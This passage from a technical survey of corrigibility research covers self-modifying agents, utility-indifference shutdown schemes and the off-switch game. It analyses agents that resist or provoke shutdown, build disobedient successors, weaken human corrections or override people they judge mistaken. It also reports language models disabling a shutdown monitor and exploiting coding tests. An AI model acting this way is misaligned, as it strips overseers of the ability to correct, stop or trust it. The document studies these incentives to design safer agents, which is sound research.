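Designers can avoid this by building the learning into a fixed utility function. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which an agent weights a pool of possible utility functions according to what it observes. Hibbard points out that this is equivalent to a single, unchanging utility function of the whole history. An agent with this function has no need to rewrite its goal when new evidence arrives, and it would score lower on its own utility function if it ignored that evidence. However, the rule for turning evidence into weights is part of the fixed goal, so if the designers got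 that rule wrong, the agent has a reason to protect the mistake.

An agent that can modify itself may also remove its own exploration. Suppose the chess agent plays a random move 10 per cent of the time, and random moves earn 0.1. It then averages 0.55 per step, for a total value of 5.5. If it removes the exploration from its code after the present step, the total rises to 0.55 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.95. The change is an improvement according to the agent's present beliefs, but exploring might have shown that those beliefs were wrong. The change would also remove the exploration that safe interruptibility depends on.

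### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose initial choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one. Their Theorem 7 states that the agent's expected loss from step t onwards, compared with what its initial policy would achieve, can be as large as

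the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. If the initial choice has to be within ε of the best, δ can therefore be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, and this limit grows exponentially. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total value at stake is 10, and the limit grows as follows:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step onwards |
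|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.03 |
| 31 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 1.94 |
| 67 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, it earns 1 on each of the first 66 steps, passing control to a new policy each time, and then earns nothing from step 67 onwards. Discounted to the first step, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error.

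Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care as little about step 67 as the discounting implies, they have lost almost nothing. But if they added discounting only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, the agent has failed to do what they wanted.

The contrast with ordinary agents also depends on Tětek and colleagues' assumption that an agent that can't modify itself is nearly optimal in every situation it could reach. For a self-modifying agent, they assume this only at the start. Without the stronger assumption, an agent with a fixed policy could also work for 66 steps and then stop, because its policy can take the history into account. Their result is a worst case, and they do not claim that every self-modifying agent will deteriorate. But it shows that checking the initial policy is not enough unless something ensures that its successors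 are equally accurate.

By contrast, when a perfect optimiser's knowledge is wrong, its loss has a limit that does not grow with time. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If its probabilities for the next percept are off by at most 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. The loss from a wrong discount factor is also bounded. The agent does what is best according to its slightly wrong knowledge, and by Theorem 16 it won't replace itself with anything worse by that standard.

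This stability is reassuring if the original error is small, but it also means that a perfect optimiser with a badly wrong goal will not fix it. An imperfect optimiser may instead need correction because it drifts. Tětek and colleagues leave out any way for people to correct the agent, and present their results as a further reason to study corrigibility.

Tětek and colleagues also correct Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16, stating that it holds only "almost surely", meaning that there may be exceptions with probability zero. Under the definitions in both papers, though, every percept has a positive probability, so no finite sequence of percepts has probability zero. The correction would matter for an agent that considers some percepts impossible. Such an agent could select a successor that behaves badly after one of them, because it would expect no loss from doing so.

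### When self-improvement undermines learning

An agent might also change how it learns. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent can still learn from a limited amount of data after such changes. They call it a "utility-learning tension" when a modification raises the agent's present utility but weakens the conditions for reliable learning.

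Wang and colleagues use supervised learning as their model, in which a program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. At any time, the agent has a class of predictors to choose from. The paper measures the size of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way. A class with a VC dimension of 20, for instance, can perfectly fit some set of 20 examples even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit to so few examples is little evidence that a predictor will label new ones correctly.

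In one example, an agent uses a polynomial to separate two kinds of points on a line, and raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. The class of polynomials of degree up to d has VC dimension d + 1 when used this way. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the data, so an agent that judges itself by fit may keep raising it. Without a cap on the degree, the agent can end up with a class too large to learn reliably from any fixed amount of data.

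By Theorem 1, the agent can learn reliably from any data distribution if and only if the union of all the predictor classes it could reach through its own modifications has finite VC dimension. Limiting each class separately is not enough, because a class with a single predictor has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move among enough such classes can fit anything.

Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two gates. An agent may accept a modification only if:

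- its error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error, and τ is a chosen margin
- the new class lies within a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension suited to the amount of data.

If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, validation error has to fall by 8 points. Sampling error can account for at most 6 of these, so the true error has fallen by at least 2. An agent that starts with an error of 30 per cent, when the best possible is 10 per cent, can therefore make at most ten modifications.

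The guarantee fails if the agent can rewrite the gates, and it may have a reason to do so because the gates block changes that would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unalterable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to pass a similar test. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress and do not claim to resolve it.

The tension depends partly on the agent being short-sighted. It accepts a modification if it can prove an immediate increase in utility, whereas a Gödel machine compares the modification with everything its present code might achieve later. A realistic agent would also decline a modification if it correctly foresaw that its predictions would get worse. Wang and colleagues' proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes a utility function with an explicit bonus for larger classes. Theorem 1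 holds without such a bonus, but it does not imply that an agent will choose unlimited growth.

The theorem is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning because it assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's actions influence what it observes next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than these worst-case limits suggest, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still learn well in practice.

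Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to human correction in a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They describe a learner that responds to both task reward and human corrections, and gradually edits its update rule to give corrections less weight. If each edit halves that weight, after five edits the same correction changes the learner only 1/32 as much. Its task performance may stay the same or even improve. They call this "structural incorrigibility" because the agent has lost the ability to learn from the correction, whether or not it has any motive to resist.

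Wang and colleagues' argument for why an agent would make such edits is similar to Everitt and colleagues' point about value learning. Corrections can lower the utility the agent expects under its current goal, so it gains by weakening their effect. In their position paper, Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis supported by a small synthetic study, and do not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems. If it is right, testing an agent's current behaviour would miss the problem. Wang and colleagues propose giving the agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much its later behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections did not cover.

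## Corrigibility by balancing two utility functions

The chess agent in the previous section would have given up as much as 2.7 units of utility to stop its designers from correcting its goal. If the correction came with a bonus of 2.7, the agent would have no reason to resist it. Utility indifference adds such a bonus, calculated so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not people intervene. The bonus also affects what the agent does before any intervention, which causes most of the method's problems.

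### A shutdown button in three steps

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the term, tested the method on a very small model. The agent takes a first action a₁. It then makes an observation o, which includes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and takes a final action a₂. The programmers have written one utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

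1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It creates subordinate and successor agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Thorstad drops the third requirement from the list, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

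If U_N included a penalty for each kind of manipulation, the agent would look for methods the penalties miss. Thornley sees the same weakness in training an aversion. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to let the agent run such a search, even if it will probably fail, and want a utility function that gives the agent no reason to start one.

### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown fails

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does, with a fixed payoff c for shutting down. Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 without a press, and there is an even chance of a press. A manipulative action, such as deceiving the programmers, is worth only 9 but rules out a press. The agent compares

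Default: ½ × 10 + ½ × c = 5 + ½c

Manipulation: 9

It manipulates the programmers whenever c is below 8. Theorem 1 states that every action of this kind, which costs the agent something and makes a press less likely, has such a threshold. The proof gives the formula

threshold = v − pχ/δ

where v is the value of the manipulative action without a press, χ is what it costs compared with the default, p is the chance of no press under the default, and δ is the increase in that chance. Here the threshold is 9 − (½ × 1)/½ = 8.

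Theorem 2 covers the opposite mistake. If another action makes a button press certain, that action is worth c, which is more than 5 + ½c when c is above 10. An agent that can't reach the button might then do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it.

Any payoff between 8 and 10 avoids both problems in this example. But as with the off switch in the first section, the safe range shrinks as tampering gets easier, and it moves as the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that was indifferent has a reason to protect itself after winning the lottery.

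### The correction term

Soares and colleagues therefore replace the fixed payoff with one that depends on the agent's first action:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if someone does

They choose f so that both cases have the same expected utility after any first action:

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)

Rearranging this gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

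The first part compensates the agent for what it loses through a press, and the second cancels what it would gain. The value of f is already fixed when the agent chooses its final action, so the definition isn't circular, even though the expected values depend on that action, which depends on U, which contains f. A fixed f adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change which one is best, so after a press the agent chooses the action that is best under U_S.

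This is Theorem 3, and it satisfies requirement 1. Suppose shutting down is worth 1 under U_S. After the default action, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. After the manipulative action, the outcome is worth 9 with or without a press. The agent therefore prefers the default action, 10 to 9, however likely a press is.

Theorem 4 generalises the example. Between two options for the first action a₁, the agent always prefers the one with the higher E[U_N | no press; a₁], and the probability of a press no longer affects the comparison. It follows (Theorem 5) that before the observation, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. A safely interruptible agent plans in much the same way.

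### Disobedient successors and managed news

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. Software that halts the machines when someone presses the button takes slightly longer to write. U_S gives 0 if everything halts and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

| Software | Value without a press | U_S after a press | f | Total after a press |
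|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. If the button is pressed, the correction term compensates the agent for the whole loss of 1,000 and adds the 0.01 that the quicker software is worth when the button is not pressed. By Theorem 6, the agent makes this choice no matter how small the gain or how great the harm, so it fails requirement 4.

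The second failure comes from the condition "no press" in the formula. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent watches a coin toss, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The correction term raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands.

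The arm doesn't affect the coin, yet the agent would give up almost 5 to build it. With an arm that presses the button after every loss, the agent values a gamble with one chance in a thousand of winning as highly as a certain win. An agent that can't reach the button could commit itself to destructive acts whenever it is disappointed, so that the programmers press the button. If the programmers would press the button after something that is very good news under U_N, the agent has an incentive to change how they react. The agent therefore violates requirements 2 and 3, even though Theorem 4 seemed to rule this out.

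Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending that people "manage the news".

### Armstrong's random event

The method's original version did not have the coin problem. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before it defected. If it didn't care about the explosion, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is more likely to succeed. The person could then still stop it.

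Armstrong uses a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, to decide whether the explosives go off, with a very high chance that they do. For each history up to X, the designers adjust the utility of every world in which the explosives go off:

new utility = old utility − (average utility if they go off) + (average utility if they don't)

They need access to the AI's utility function to do this, but they don't have to understand it. They also have to leave some chance that the explosives fail. Otherwise the second average would cover only impossible worlds, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

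*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a design in which the button sends a signal along a wire, and the random event almost always lets it through. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent's compensation is what it would have had if the event had blocked the signal. The coin would still have been tails, so the compensation is 0 and the agent expects 5 with or without the arm. By contrast, Soares and colleagues' version compensates for the press itself, which the agent can make depend on the coin.

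The 2015 paper also extends the method to changes of goal. It begins with an agent that considers cake and death equally likely to be the right thing to produce. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it expects its programmer to answer "cake" if asked. Asking is then worth 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. To prevent this, Armstrong derives the condition that, given any fact, none of the agent's actions may change the probability it expects to assign to each goal. It was unclear how to build such an agent, so Armstrong turned to indifference.

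When an agent with goal u receives a signal to adopt goal v, its utility becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the signal is blocked)

plus any constants from earlier changes. If the agent expects 6 from its old goal and 8 from its new one, it receives an adjustment of −2 and still expects 6. Armstrong proves that it acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

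The drawback is that the agent does not prepare for the change. Armstrong points out that it might dismantle the button if it needed the materials, and would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. It would also accept a bet at any odds that the signal won't get through. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* reports a more general objection by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Anything that makes the agent worse at pursuing its second goal also increases its compensation, so an agent that can modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

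### Counterfactual compensation

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. The agent would consider what would happen if something unrelated prevented the button from being pressed, rather than the cases in which nobody happens to press it. The odds of the coin flip would then remain even.

The timing of the calculation also matters. If the compensation were fixed at 5 before the toss, the arm would be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, which is still more than 5. If the agent calculates the compensation after the coin has landed tails, the compensation is 0 and the arm adds nothing.

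Arbital describes a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor that avoids this problem by evaluating both cases as if an outside intervention had set the button. The coin is then worth 5 with or without the arm. The article suggests that such an agent might misbehave in other ways. Because it ignores the real connections between the button and the rest of the world, it could assign almost no probability to what is actually happening.

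Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give two other constructions. Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband, loses 1 for serving a guest without one, and loses 1 if a person finds that it assigned a wristband wrongly. People check only 1 per cent of guests. A young-looking guest is underage with probability ⅔, so the robot loses about 0.007 on average by giving that guest a wristband and can then gain almost 1 at the bar, which leads it to give everyone a wristband.

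In the policy counterfactual, the reward at the bar depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Serving the young-looking guest is now worth ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓, and the robot can't change that by handing out wristbands. But the method needs a suitable default policy, and it gives people no control over the real agent. With a shutdown button, the agent would shut down only if people would have pressed it under the default policy. It would ignore a press provoked by something it had actually done, which is when people most need the button to work.

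The causal counterfactual keeps the real event but bases the reward on related events that the agent can't influence. The robot's reward for drinks counts only guests whose ID a person has checked, because its guesses don't affect the result of a check. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once the real event is certain to happen, or certain not to, the agent maximises the corresponding reward.

For a button, the designers would need one event that guarantees a press whatever the agent does, and another that guarantees no press. If the agent could disable the button completely, the first event would be impossible. Until it is settled whether the button will be pressed, the agent maximises a weighted mixture of the two goals. It therefore departs somewhat from requirement 5, but it has some reason to keep its successors obedient, provided the shutdown goal penalises disobedient ones.

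### Holtman's corrigibility layer

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calculates the compensation at the moment of the press, from the state the world is then in:

f = (value of continuing with the normal goal) − (value of switching to the shutdown goal)

Holtman tested this on a simulated agent that runs a car factory and predicts the future perfectly. The agent can build 10 cars per step. Each petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. People press the button after six steps unless the agent lobbies them. It can build one car fewer and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

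Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any lobbying power, and with enough power it avoided the press for the whole run. A reward of exactly 2 for each electric car after the press stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one, as Theorems 1 and 2 would predict. With Holtman's f, it did not lobby at any level of lobbying power tested.

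Suppose the factory ran forever with a discount factor of 0.9. Continuing with petrol cars would be worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 and switching to electric ones 100, so f would be 100. The agent would expect 200 with or without a press, so the only effect of lobbying would be that it made one fewer car.

Holtman also simulated attaching the arm to a bet that would either double one step's production or reduce it to nothing. An agent with Soares and colleagues' correction term took the bet even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent took it only when the chance was better than even, and was indifferent at exactly 50 per cent. The arm did not affect its decision, so it will still cause a press if a good bet comes with an arm attached. It will also take any action that affects the button and happens to increase production by 1 per cent. Holtman proposes making tampering require substantial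 resources, for example by having the agent treat the absence of regular, cryptographically signed messages as a press.

Holtman attributes the failure on requirement 4 partly to the earlier model. Nothing in that model could alter the agent's utility function, so the agent had no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent is one of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents, which judge a successor by their present goal. If the agent rewrote its shutdown goal so that its successor kept making petrol cars after the press, the outcome would score −200 under its present shutdown goal. The compensation would still be 100, because the agent calculates it for the original shutdown goal, so the total would be −100, compared with 200 if the agent left the goal alone. Holtman proves that the agent has an incentive to preserve its shutdown goal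 whenever there is some chance of a press.

The incentive doesn't extend to equipment. When a process was about to destroy the electric production line, the agent wouldn't give up even one car to save it. Losing the line makes switching to the shutdown goal worth less, but the compensation rises to cover the loss, as it did for the construction machinery. Holtman adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs to shut down properly, and enforces it with a penalty of 10,000 when the value of switching falls below a set minimum. With the penalty, the agent saved the line and no longer built a second petrol line that it couldn't stop.

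A subordinate agent that makes only petrol engines would escape the penalty, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subordinates they can stop and redirect, but this is an assumption and not part of the proof.

The proof shows that before a button press the agent acts exactly like an agent with the normal goal, apart from the effect of the penalty, and that afterwards it acts exactly like one with the shutdown goal. The proof has three conditions: the agent can preserve its reward function without loss, and neither the rewards nor the laws of the simulated world depend on which reward function the agent is running. The first condition fails if someone offers the agent a large enough bribe to delete its compensation. In one simulation, the agent refused a bribe of 4 petrol cars but accepted 6.

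While trying to complete the proof, Holtman found that without the third condition, the agent can gain by building a device that wrecks the factory if it detects an agent running the pure shutdown goal. The real agent runs the combined function, so the device never goes off. But the device reduces the calculated value of switching, from 100 to 0, which raises the compensation to 200. The agent then collects 100 + 200 = 300 after a press, so it lobbies for an early press. A revised correction term removes this incentive and needs only the first condition.

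The layer also makes the agent waste resources, because the agent does not plan for the coming button press. In one run, it upgraded the petrol line just before the press ended petrol production, and never used the upgrade.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson changes the agent's choices as well as its rewards. The construction, the corrigibility transformation, has four steps:

- Each action gets an immediate reward equal to its long-run value under the original goal, and the agent ignores all later rewards.
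- The agent gains the power to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost.
- The reward for an action is the value it would have if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does refuse them.
- Accepting updates earns a small bonus.

Leike and colleagues' off-switch grid, where a detour lets the agent disable the interruption, shows how this works. With a bonus of 1, the average scores are:

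| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | −29 | 43 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 38 | 38 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 38 | 39 |

An agent that can freely refuse an update has no reason to take the detour. The bonus for being willing to accept an update also removes its reason to refuse. The agent receives this bonus even if no update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

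Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance up to the first update request. The performance comparison assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't increase the reward by tampering with its goal.

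In this theorem, "corrigible" means only that the agent never chooses an action because it would prevent an update. The agent would still sell its off switch for parts if it could make a profit. Hudson acknowledges that agents may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel always has some downside for the agent.

Requirement 4 needs an extension in which the agent can also refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, and receives a penalty larger than any possible gain if it creates any that aren't corrigible. The theorem takes the list of penalised actions as given, and Hudson leaves open what counts as creating an agent.

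The designers must also give the agent a real ability to refuse updates. The agent has to refuse some during training to learn the value of refusing, much as a safely interruptible agent must ignore some interruptions. If training then fails to make the agent prefer to accept updates, the agent can resist them reliably and without penalty.

In Hudson's version of the off-switch grid, agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended. Agents trained with the ordinary reward, with extra rewards for updates, or with no ability to refuse almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. When the models had the information needed to disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. This fell to 1 per cent when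 the prompt described the transformed goal.

The models still exploited the tests in about 92 per cent of cases, which is consistent with the theory, since the transformation leaves the original goal in place. The experiment is weaker evidence about incentives, because the prompt included an instruction to value accepting shutdown, and the models may just have followed it. Hudson suggests testing the transformation in training next.

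### How the methods compare on the five requirements

An indifferent agent may still tamper with the button when this does not lower its expected utility, so most entries for requirements 2 and 3 are conditional.

| Method | 1. Shuts down | 2. Doesn't prevent a press | 3. Doesn't cause a press | 4. Successors obey | 5. Otherwise normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues' term | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, as if no press will come |
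| Policy counterfactual | No | If tampering has a cost | If tampering has a cost | Some incentive | Mixes both goals |
| Causal counterfactual | Yes | If tampering has a cost | If tampering has a cost | Some incentive | Mixes both goals until settled |
| Holtman's layer | Yes | If tampering has a cost | If tampering has a cost | Own goal proved, subordinates partly assumed | Yes, apart from the penalty |
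| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | If tampering has a cost | If tampering has a cost | With the extension | Yes, until the first request |

Holtman counts all five requirements as met, given the proof's conditions and suitable physical safeguards. Hudson claims to meet the first three and the fifth, and to meet the fourth with the extension. Whether indifference leads to obedience in general depends on further conditions, which causal models make precise.

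Requirement 4 is the hardest because it conflicts with requirement 5. A pure U_N maximiser would save time on the construction software, so an agent that uses that time to make its machines obedient is no longer maximising U_N. Soares and colleagues leave open how much effort the agent should put into this. If it had to preserve its shutdown behaviour at any cost, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Holtman and Hudson both resolve this with a large penalty, while *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utilities so that the task counts only after the safety requirements.

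The programmers also have to write U_S before they switch the agent on, so they must decide in advance how it should stop. If the order comes when an agent is halfway through constructing a building, halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site safely could keep parts of the agent running for days. Holtman proposes making the second goal one of accepting new instructions, so that people can specify how to stop when they know the circumstances. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) develops the idea with an input terminal through which people can revise the agent's goal repeatedly. The agent may still have an incentive to manipulate the people at the terminal. The design suppresses this incentive partially, and in some cases fully.

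## The off-switch game and deference under uncertainty

An indifferent agent has no incentive to resist shutdown, but it also has none to keep its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for an agent that would prefer to keep the switch. Their robot's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it is unsure what that is. If the person presses the switch, the robot learns something about its goal, so it has a reason to let them decide.

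### How the game works

A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch or bypassing the human in some other way. It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows the action or switches the robot off. It can also switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

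| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework by the same researchers. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. In CIRL, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows, and the robot learns about it from what the human does.

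A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's best alternative is to act or to switch itself off, whichever has the higher expected value. The advantage of waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. The human can choose the better of U and 0 for each value of U, while a robot that decides alone must make one choice for all of them.

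Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advantage of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents by refusing bad proposals.

Normally an agent in an MDP can replace an uncertain reward function with its average without changing its behavior. This assumes the agent can't learn more about the reward. In the off-switch game the robot can learn from the human's decision, and averaging would leave out the value of that information. Waiting is valuable because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning struck the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would prefer to act. Thorstad's argument that a shutdown request can change an agent's preference relies on the same link between the decision and U.

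### Humans who make mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

This falls below 2, the value of acting, when p is above 0.4. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula that allows any distribution of U and different error rates for good and bad actions. (The theorem as printed has the chance of a correct refusal where the chance of a wrong approval belongs, but the proof has it right.)

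If the human sometimes approves bad actions but never refuses good ones, waiting is worth 6 − 4p. This never falls below 2, the value of acting without waiting, because the robot would have taken those bad actions anyway. If the human errs only by refusing good actions, waiting is worth 6 − 6p, and the robot prefers to act once p exceeds ⅔. A robot inclined to act therefore bypasses people because they might stop a good action.

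Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that this human allows the action is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. With β = 5, the human misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives

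Δ = σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's decision depends more strongly on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has poor judgement, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

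A robot that is certain about U defers only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the robot estimates the human's utilities from their signals. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be poor at choosing what to propose. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

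They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot in the example could disable its switch, discover U in some other way, and then decide, that option would be worth 6, the same as waiting for a perfectly rational human and more than waiting for one who makes any mistakes. The robot has an incentive to defer only while it depends on the human for information about U.

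### Whether a robot should always defer

If the robot is confident enough, even a very low error rate removes its reason to wait. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

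0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Therefore, if ε is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob books without asking. An answer could be wrong because Rob mishears it, or because Alice lies or deceives herself about what she wants. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking once he is confident enough.

An agent can also value learning what people prefer without deferring to them. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still do as it liked, listening would never lower its expected utility. But with ε at 2 per cent, it would make the booking even if she refused, because it would attribute her refusal to error.

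An agent may not value information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that artificial agents may not meet these conditions. Designers might want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent sometimes avoids evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow that it might update wrongly. Refusing free information can then be rational in some situations.

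An agent that overrules a mistaken person may be doing the right thing. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step, infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far, and does what it thinks the human would like best. They prove that with a correct model, this robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational (Theorem 3). In their simulations, the robot became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. When the human was less rational, the robot took longer to learn their preferences but eventually gained more by overruling them. On this view, how far a robot obeys should depend on whether it or the human is the better judge of what the human wants.

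Neth accepts that Rob's choice is rational given its beliefs, but points out that those beliefs might be badly wrong. If they are right and ε is 2 per cent, Rob gains 0.32 on average by not asking. If the booking's utility is actually spread between −90 and 10, Alice loses 40 on average when Rob books without asking and 0.32 when it asks. Someone who thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that Rob's beliefs are wrong in this way would want Rob to ask, but Rob's calculation leaves that chance out.

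The off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't write down the right reward function, but specifying the right prior beliefs for the agent about people's preferences may be just as hard. Neth describes a dilemma for the hope of building what Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, calls "provably beneficial" AI. Strong assumptions about an agent support strong theorems but may hold for few real agents, and weakening them to cover more agents means guaranteeing much less.

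### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues also tested robots with faulty models of human preferences. A robot whose model leaves out something people care about is less obedient than it should be. Suppose a delivery robot assumes that people care only about speed and energy use, and someone orders it to take a slower route that uses more energy, because that route is quieter. None of the preferences the robot considers would make this route the best, so it treats the order as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the model, by contrast, makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now, and give robots models that are too complex rather than too simple.

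They also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. A robot that acts on whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable should almost always follow the first order if its model is adequate. If the robot's model implies that it should disobey the first order, the model is probably at fault, and the robot should obey instead.

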